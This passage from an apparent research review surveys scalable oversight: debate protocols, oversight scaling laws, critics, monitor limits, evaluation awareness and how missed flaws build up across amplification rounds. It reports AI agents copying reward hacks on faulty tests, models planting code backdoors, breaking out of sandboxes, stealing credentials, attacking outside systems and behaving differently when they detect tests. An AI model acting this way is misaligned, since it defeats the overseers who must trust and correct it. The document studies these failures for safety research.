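*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which a debater doesn't have to find the error. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

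Alice gains reward when she correctly says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and loses reward when she is wrong. In the example with ten ranges, Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can choose one and say that his estimate is too low. If we assume the next step reveals the truth, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of zero. She is also rewarded for her original answer, but the amount depends on the probability Bob gives that answer, which is low because he knows that x has factors. Alice no longer benefits from hiding the error, because she can't find it either.

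The rules must also let an honest Alice win. Rewards therefore grow each round so that she can recover from early losses. If Bob gives false estimates at first, she more than makes up for them when he finally tells the truth or the human judge corrects him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to the subclaims in her argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

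In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. The 2026 version corrects an earlier definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem.

If an argument is unstable, Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from winning, but an honest Alice may lose too. That is safer than letting a dishonest Alice win, but arguments that something has no flaws are often unstable. "None of these 20 files leaks passwords" is false if one file leaks, so ρ is 20, the highest possible value for 20 subclaims. With three levels of such claims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/20⁴, or 1/160,000. A developer could make the argument more stable by asking for overlapping evidence, such as several tests of each file, but someone would have to design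 tests that don't all fail for the same reason.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation Bob needs. The theorem's bound on the size of his calculation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10¹⁸ for twenty, so debaters would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is also an average over a particular mix of questions, so she could still win on rare ones. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training still has to find it.

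### From toy tasks to teams of agents

The toy problems in the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues mainly tested whether dividing work could increase ability. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the agent has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. For 20 shuffles, the hand-written algorithm that replaced H asked where the item would be after ten, and then where it would go in another ten.

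On all five tasks, the agents learned almost as quickly as agents trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The team of copies made slightly more mistakes on harder questions, because getting each one right depended on correct answers to several simpler questions.

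The algorithm made one kind of check. When the task was to find the shortest route through a network, it tested whether the first stop an agent suggested was next to the starting point. If not, it marked the answer as inconclusive. An inspector can easily confirm this kind of mistake, and nobody had trained the agents to hide mistakes. The algorithm also got correct answers to the most basic questions. Christiano and colleagues said the experiments gave no evidence on whether people could divide interesting real-world tasks.

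Ought, a research nonprofit, came closer to testing inspection. In an experiment it described in 2020, participants judged short arguments about film reviews, but each person saw only one step of an argument. Together they could recognise some of the invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, which made the method unreliable even for arguments only a few steps long.

More recent experiments show that agents in a team can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the problem instead. Agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When agents in teams saw in the shared record that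 a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, a reviewer agent examined each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. So accurate detection didn't stop cheating from spreading, probably in part because the rejected code showed other agents how to pass the faulty test.

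The results suggest a problem for reliability amplification, which relies on agents discussing their proposals before they vote. Discussion can help good agents agree, but it can also spread one agent's lapse to others, so the chance of two lapsing together may be much higher than the 3 in a million calculated earlier. An overseer could reduce this risk by collecting each copy's report before the copies see each other's work. Vaid also found that warnings from honest agents helped. When the record included one cheater and its cheating was unlabeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, so an overseer would need to raise its objections before accepting any work.

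Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test. The agents that copied the cheating were doing the work rather than inspecting it, so the experiments don't show whether an inspector that sees a colleague overlook a flaw becomes more likely to overlook it too.

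## How often overseers catch flaws in measured tests

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an AI overseer's chance of success depends on its own ability and that of the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to misbehave undetected.

Both players have Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

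1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, one 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

Each model has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare models' answers, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to plateau at both low and high levels of general ability. Below a certain level, a model can't play at all, so small gains in ability make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as anyone can. Further gains in ability then make no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

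The test used a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The results roughly followed the curve, and the strongest models levelled off once they found the best strategy, which is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16.

The upper plateau matters for iterated amplification because a team can become more capable in general without getting better at finding flaws. If H and 20 copies of A(1) already inspect some kind of code as well as their evidence allows, adding copies might help them write better code but won't let them catch more leaks.

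### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had 14 language models play four games that resemble real oversight, though a few models sat out a game. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a sixth player who secretly eliminates one of them each night. In Debate, a model judges three rounds of argument between two others. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional AI and its monitor each send five actions a month to a third model, which narrates the results and decides after five months whether the AI has escaped.

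The last column of the table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher, with the number of intermediate overseers that works best for the Guard.

| Game | What improves with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Detection, and deception somewhat less | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judging, but not debating | 51.7% |
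| Backdoor Code | Attacking, and detection much less | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitoring, but hardly escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games partly because a judge who guesses at random would be right 50% of the time, while a Guard that acts at random in those games almost never wins.

All four estimates are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. Engels and colleagues extended the straight lines they had fitted to their results, assuming that the trends would continue without a plateau.

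This assumption is questionable for Backdoor Code. The Houdini had up to five attempts to alter a competition-level program so that it passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the Houdini chose. The Guard then judged the program five times and went with the majority. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The Guards were as likely to spot a working backdoor written by a strong model as one written by a weak model. If that pattern continued, the Guard's success rate would level off at the share of working backdoors it catches, and 10.0% might be too pessimistic. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards.

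The Houdinis were instructed to misbehave, and Engels and colleagues note that people would often find the resulting backdoors obvious. An agent that acquired a disposition to misbehave in training might hide it better, or might be unaware of it.

### Why a chain can have too many links

One way to oversee a much stronger model is to start with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and count iterated amplification among the methods that use the idea. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance.

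Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability raises a player's game rating by one point. The final target's general ability is 400 points higher than the first Guard's.

| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Guard's remaining advantage | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
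| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Splitting the gap in two helps because each Guard keeps half of its advantage. But a Guard with a 400-point advantage still loses one game in 11, however small the step, so eventually the extra games add more risk of a loss than the smaller gaps remove.

The best number of steps depends on which side the game favours. When it strongly favours the Guard, the best number approaches one step for every 174 points of the gap in general ability, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500. When it favours the Houdini at equal ability, a single step is best, because a longer chain only adds games that the Guard will probably lose. In Backdoor Code, where attackers gain more from general ability than defenders do, two steps are best for mid-sized gaps and one step for larger ones.

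These Guards are weaker than the systems they oversee, whereas iterated amplification assumes an overseer stronger than the new agent. Engels and colleagues leave that case out, reasoning that nobody needs to oversee a model if they already have a more capable one they trust. Iterated amplification still needs oversight in that case, because its trusted overseer is a slow team and training is meant to replace it with something faster.

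By the same formula, an overseer like the one in the table, but 200 points more capable than its trainee, would do much better, succeeding 97% of the time in one round and 76% of the time over nine rounds. But the formula assumes that general ability translates into skill at inspection. That assumption can fail, as it does for the overseer that can't find a plagiarised source among 10 million stories.

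Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains. They acknowledge that in a real chain, the outcome of one step might affect the next.

### A critic for a weaker judge

An overseer may do better if another model points out possible flaws. William Saunders and his colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for code in 2024, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

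*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model solves a problem and argues for its answer. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. The weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. For comparison, in a setup called consultancy, the judge hears only from the first copy. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers.

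The judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is 41%, because it catches none of the 30 incorrect answers.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge's own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
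| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the last two. A simpler judge prompt reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct answers as before. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, so a judge can sometimes confirm a flaw in work it could not have done.

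Two conditions held in all three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The table's last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts. When a critic was present, gpt-oss-20B mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish this pattern as a rule.

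H could easily make the same mistake as gpt-oss-20B. In the code-review example, H reads 20 reports and very little of the code, so the review depends on H choosing the reports that need checking and then checking them. The experiment also suggests that H doesn't need a long debate, since further rounds of argument added nothing to the improvement from the critic's first statement.

The critic in this experiment was as capable as the model it criticised and had no incentive to hide that model's flaws. In iterated amplification, the copies of A(1) that help H are individually weaker than A(2), while a second copy of A(2) would be capable enough but might share A(2)'s flaw. When the critics were wrong, they usually approved a bad answer rather than reporting a fault that wasn't there, which is the more dangerous error when others rely on the overseer's approval.

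### Weak critics of strong models

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested critics weaker than the models they criticised. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model can simply suggest that the answer overlooks a condition or needs another check, without finding the exact mistake.

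With comments from Phi-4-mini, a model about a quarter of its size, Phi-4 improved from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following precise instructions. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% of a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, but its comments raised the larger Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

Some of the improvement may have come from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues didn't test a strong model that revised its answer without critiques, but they did test revision with the most harmful critiques. On the instruction-following test, with 16 attempts allowed per task, Phi-4 succeeded at 88.0% of tasks even with the harmful critiques, compared with 77.8% without critiques or revision. On the science questions, it did slightly worse with the harmful critiques, at 83.3% compared with 83.8%.

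Jin and colleagues also trained strong models in repeated passes. In each pass, the current model answered questions, the weak critic commented on the answers, and the model learned to answer as it would after reading the comments. The average score on the instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a smaller model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

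In this training, as in iterated amplification, the model keeps changing and receives new criticism each time. But the critic stays the same throughout, and the model never becomes part of the overseer. The procedure also keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so it needs an answer key that H doesn't have.

### What monitors could have noticed

A low detection rate can result from a poor overseer or from poor evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates these two causes by working out the best score any monitor could achieve. In Xu's main test, a customer asks an assistant for personal information, and the assistant replies with a value. The monitor reads this exchange and decides whether the value leaked from another customer's record.

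A monitor's score is the average of two percentages, the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean replies it approves. No monitor can score higher than

½ + ½TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different leaks and clean replies look. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if no reply could be either.

If the assistant gives a customer someone else's ordinary address, the reply looks just like a clean one. The total variation distance (TV) between leaking and clean replies is then 0, and even the best monitor is right only half the time. If the assistant says "your delivery address is O+", giving a blood type instead of an address, TV is 1, and a 20-line program scores 100% on leaks like this. Nine language models averaged 60.9% on these leaks, and the best reached 70%.

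Xu found no link between a model's general capability and how far it fell short, though a sample of nine could have revealed only a strong link. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the low scores may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. Those models may still fail for the same reason, which is that the tested models could recognise the problem but had not checked for it. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

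Better instructions made no difference for leaks that look like clean replies, and the monitor needed other evidence. Xu reran the same request with different data in the other customer's record. If the reply changes, it must depend on data that should not have influenced it.

| What the monitor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% |
| One exchange, and instructions to imagine a second and compare them | 50.4% |
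| Two real exchanges | 65.8% |
| Two real exchanges, and instructions to compare them | 90.0% |

The models gained nothing from imagining the second exchange because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. Their guesses matched the real result 1.2% of the time.

Xu argues that no amount of amplification helps a judge whose evidence fits both possibilities equally well, as with the encrypted cat picture. Two verdicts on the same leaking file, one with the notice and one without, would be better evidence about A(2)'s vendor shortcut.

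Comparing two runs also requires deciding which differences matter. Monitors that compared only the value the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that value, but only 1.4% of leaks in a detail that the assistant mentioned in passing. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in passing details, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges. An overseer that doesn't know what kind of flaw it is looking for faces the same choice between missing most unexpected flaws and raising too many false alarms.

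Xu's project also produced an unplanned test of inspectors. Two leading language models checked an early version of the benchmark, which covered 40 kinds of personal information, and found nothing in any of them that would give the leaks away. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have scored well without understanding the exchange. Each pair looked fine by itself, and the pattern showed only across all of them. This is only one case, but nobody had planted the flaw, and fixing it overturned three of Xu's findings.

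### Signs that models recognise tests

Xu points out that a system that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Suppose A(2) has a flaw that shows in 10% of real cases, but it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The flaw will then show in only 2% of tests, and an overseer who takes 2% as the real rate will underestimate the problem by a factor of five.

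The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that one of the results was that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

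Anthropic has also used interpretability tools to examine records of automated behavioural tests. A judge model scored how far the tested model treated the situation as a test and let this affect its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the records showed such an effect on a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because an overseer cannot correct its estimates from the percentage alone.

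The correction could go in either direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In simulated repeats of a security incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that Claude Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

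Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In other tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research of its own accord. But AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. Clean cases in an amplified overseer's inspection are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of clean cases in ordinary use.

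### What laboratories run

Leading AI companies don't appear to use iterated amplification or debate to oversee their models in production. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, say there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using any scalable oversight protocol this way. A company could be using one without disclosing it, but outsiders would then have no detection rates to examine.

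In practice, companies use simpler methods. Taylor and colleagues say that one language model commonly monitors another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring after the fact, reviews of code changes, isolated environments, and classifiers that block certain actions. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

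*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one search in detail. After AI agents scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. While preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found a fourth incident in a set of records the agents had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first filter selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

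The first search found three of the four incidents now known. It missed the fourth because it didn't include the right records. Tests of a monitor's judgement don't measure this kind of failure. The second search covered far more, but its miss rate is unknown because nobody has an independent count of the incidents. It also relied on Claude to review other Claude models' behaviour, so the reviewer may have shared some of their errors.

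AISI had a similar problem when it built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests. Researchers estimated how much the monitor missed by comparing its results with cheating they had found by hand. They still treat its counts as lower bounds. The estimate is likely to be optimistic, because cheating found by hand is probably easier to spot than cheating nobody has found. In one case, a model facing an unsolvable task set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

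The human part of the overseer may also be getting weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that output had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. They propose that independent auditors regularly ask developers to explain their work without help from AI, and that development of a component stop if nobody can explain it. Iterated amplification assumes that H understands enough to ask the right subquestions and combine the answers, which becomes less realistic if H gets used to approving work without reading it.

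### The missing test

None of these experiments ran several full rounds of iterated amplification with subtle planted flaws and an amplified overseer. Engels and colleagues planted flaws but used weaker overseers and tested only single steps. Xu's monitors worked alone. Elasky and colleagues gave their judges help but didn't train a new model on the verdicts. Jin and colleagues trained a model repeatedly but kept the same critic throughout. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues built each agent with the help of earlier ones but didn't inspect any of them.

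Researchers could run a direct test by training many versions of A(1), some with a hidden flaw such as the vendor shortcut. H and copies of A(0) would inspect each version without knowing which were flawed. Versions that passed would help inspect A(2), and so on for several rounds. The researchers would need to include sound agents to measure false alarms. They would also need to compare the team with a single inspector given the same total computing time, to find out whether teamwork itself helps.

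Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs a model to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage. This would test a real overseer, though only for one round and against a model that is following instructions.

Even a large test would leave some uncertainty. If an overseer caught all of 100 planted flaws, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 flaws without a miss. These figures also apply only to flaws like the planted ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and nobody had thought of the bias in Xu's benchmark.

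## How missed flaws pass from one round of training to the next

In iterated amplification, one missed flaw can make later ones easier to miss. If H and the copies of A(1) approve a flawed A(2), the copies of A(2) that then help H inspect A(3) have the same flaw. Calculations that multiply the chances of success along a chain of overseers omit this effect because they assume each step is independent of the last.

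### Flaws that weaken the next inspection

Many of an agent's flaws don't affect how well it inspects the next agent. Suppose A(2) suggests clumsy variable names when it proposes a fix. H would want to correct this habit, and A(3) may well pick it up, but it doesn't make copies of A(2) any worse at finding leaks or at noticing that A(3) misses them.

The vendor shortcut weakens inspection only for files with the vendor's notice. Copies of A(2) teach A(3) to approve these files, then find nothing to correct when it does. H could still expose the problem by running a leaking file, but the helpers have become less likely to suggest doing so.

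A habit of describing risks slightly reassuringly does more damage, because H depends on the copies' reports for everything. If A(2) has this habit, H hears milder accounts of A(3)'s flaws and follows up fewer of them. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed a danger of this general sort among the obstacles that might completely defeat his approach. Amplification might magnify some kinds of error or malign optimisation, and developers might have no easy way to control them.

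Each round removes the flaws that the overseer can see, so the surviving flaws are also selected for being invisible to it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimisation concentrates the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Inspectors may also be too generous to agents that learned from them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that, in most of the pairs it tested, the judge model strongly favoured the student trained on data the judge had written. The bias was larger for smaller students. But the experiments compared answers on general chatbot benchmarks, so they don't measure how many flaws such a judge would miss.

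A serious flaw can get past careful testing. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned whenever a test had no clear grader, or no way to earn reward by misbehaving, and the researchers found it very hard to detect a problem with ordinary behavioural tests.

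They found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sabotages research, so it might inspect another model honestly. But it tampered with its own reward to get high scores, so if a developer graded its inspection reports, it might write whatever would score well. Nobody has reported testing it as an inspector.

### A worked example of the feedback

A simple model shows how this feedback might build up. All of its numbers are invented. Let x be the number of flaws that have survived inspection so far. Training a new agent adds 10 flaws, and the overseer misses a share 0.05 + 0.003x of them. It also repairs a share 0.25 − 0.02x of the inherited flaws. An overseer with no flaws therefore misses 5% of new ones, and each surviving flaw makes it worse at both detection and repair. The change in x over one round is

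10(0.05 + 0.003x) − x(0.25 − 0.02x) = 0.02x² − 0.22x + 0.5

This is zero when x is about 3.2 or 7.8. If the series starts with fewer than 7.8 flaws, the number settles near 3.2. If it starts with more, the number grows without limit. (Above 12.5 flaws the formula would make the repaired share negative. Setting that share to zero instead doesn't stop the growth.)

With 3.2 existing flaws, the overseer lets through about 0.6 new flaws per round and repairs about 0.6 old ones, so the total stays about the same. With 9 flaws, it lets through 0.77 and repairs 0.63. A developer would hardly notice that increase of 0.14, but the total reaches about 12 after ten rounds and 22 after twenty.

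The next table varies the base miss rate, the share of new flaws that an overseer with no flaws of its own would miss. The second column shows the results if surviving flaws had no effect on inspection, so that the overseer always missed new flaws at the base rate and always repaired a quarter of inherited flaws.

| Base miss rate | Flaws settle at, if inspection stays intact | Flaws settle at, with feedback | Flaws grow without limit above |
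|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| 6% | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 4.0 | no stable level | any starting point |

If missed flaws don't weaken later inspection, doubling the base miss rate from 5% to 10% doubles the number of surviving flaws. If they do weaken it, the same change makes the number keep growing instead of settling. A series that had settled at 3.2 flaws would have about 7.5 after ten more rounds and 16.5 after twenty. In this model, the number can settle only if the base miss rate stays below a limit of just over 6%.

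In this model, the width of the basin of corrigibility depends on the detector, and so does whether there is a basin at all. Descriptions of the basin usually treat its width as a fact about agents, and the detector's job as keeping each agent inside it. A developer who found a wide basin with one overseer couldn't assume that it would still be there with a slightly worse overseer, or with agents that are slightly harder to inspect. There is also little room for bad luck close to the limit. At a base miss rate of 6%, two extra missed flaws in a single round would take the series from 5 flaws to 7, past the point of recovery.

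The model treats all flaws alike, although a habit of giving reassurance might do more harm than twenty clumsy variable names. It also assumes that the overseer doesn't improve. If amplification made each overseer much better at inspection, the base miss rate might fall from round to round and the basin would widen. The outcome depends mostly on how much each surviving flaw weakens detection and repair, and nobody has measured either effect.

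### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

Experiments in 2026 tested whether problems grow when a model learns repeatedly from its own outputs. Two of them reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that traits usually persist or fade. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They trained Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on a few examples of one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misalignment or superstitious optimism. They then had the trained model write new examples, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the cycle. Another model scored the trait's strength out of 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

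When the models wrote and learned from free-form documents, traits were amplified in 12 of 270 runs. Amplification was also rare with chat answers, and small changes to the setup could prevent it. Superstitious optimism grew in one setting that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Ten repeats of one amplified run with new random seeds produced no amplification. When a trait did grow, the answers usually became less coherent, and in one case they turned into strings of lucky emojis.

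With enough data, a mystical, effusive tone stayed at about the same strength for 20 cycles. Flaws that persist without growing can still harm iterated amplification. They accumulate if each round misses a few more, and each one can weaken every later inspection.

The exception was preference training, which pushes a model towards one set of answers and away from another. Roe and colleagues trained the model to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's. Traits often grew when each cycle continued from the previous model, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

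Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a much more alarming effect. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees an extra cue, and the student learns to respond the same way without it. The student then becomes the next teacher.

The experiment used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. The cue was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After six passes through the 20 requests with "Excellent", Qwen3 14B's compliance with a separate benchmark of 440 harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94% after four passes. The models' scores on mathematics and instruction-following held up, so general tests of ability would not have revealed the problem. Among Qwen3 models of six sizes, the effect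 increased with size. These figures come from the pass at which harmful compliance peaked on a validation set, so they show how bad the effect can get rather than where training typically ends.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words. Each update builds this change into the model, and the cue then shifts the updated model a little further. Two control experiments support this explanation. Compliance didn't rise when the original model remained the teacher throughout, or when they simply trained the model on the same 20 safe answers.

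| Training | Do weights carry over? | Does the teacher keep changing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the previous model's answers or documents (Roe and colleagues) | No | Yes | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Preference training, restarted each cycle (Roe and colleagues) | No | Yes | Mostly no growth |
| Preference training, continued each cycle (Roe and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Traits often grew |
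| Self-distillation with a cue (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Harmful compliance rose sharply |
| Self-distillation with a fixed teacher (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Yes | No | No rise |

The results therefore conflict less than one would expect from the papers' titles. Problems grew reliably only when the weights carried over and the teacher also kept changing. This explanation is tentative because nobody has tried restarting the self-distillation from the original model after each pass.

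Whether training pushes the model in a consistent direction probably matters too. Copying loses a little detail each time but has no particular direction, whereas preference training and the cue push the model the same way in every round. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", the same loop didn't make the models more compliant. The two papers also differ in that Roe and colleagues tested whether a trait they had planted would grow, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the loss of existing safety training. Refusals may be unusually easy to lose because they depend heavily on an answer's first few words.

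Self-distillation resembles a very small version of iterated amplification, because the student learns from a teacher that is the same model with something extra. Here the extra was only the word "Excellent", which is much weaker than the help H gets from 20 helpers, and nobody inspected the student between updates. In one variation, another model commented on each answer, and harmful compliance still rose from 31% to 55%. But this commenter was told to give only positive feedback, so it would have praised a harmful answer as readily as a refusal. A competent overseer would soon notice a model that had started explaining how to build weapons. The experiment shows that updates which look harmless one at a time can add up to a serious flaw, but it didn't test whether an amplified overseer would miss that flaw.

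In the single-agent version that Christiano expected developers to use, the weights carry over between rounds while the teacher keeps changing. Restarting each round from a fixed early model might prevent some of the build-up of missed flaws, but it would require more training, and each new agent would still learn from the flawed agent's answers.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Those answers can carry a flaw even if they show no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student, which starts from the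 same base model and never sees the instruction, often comes to name the owl as its favourite animal.

If flaws can pass in this way, H could read every review that A(3) learned from and find nothing wrong, and A(3) could still have inherited A(2)'s flaw. How worrying this is depends on when the effect occurs.

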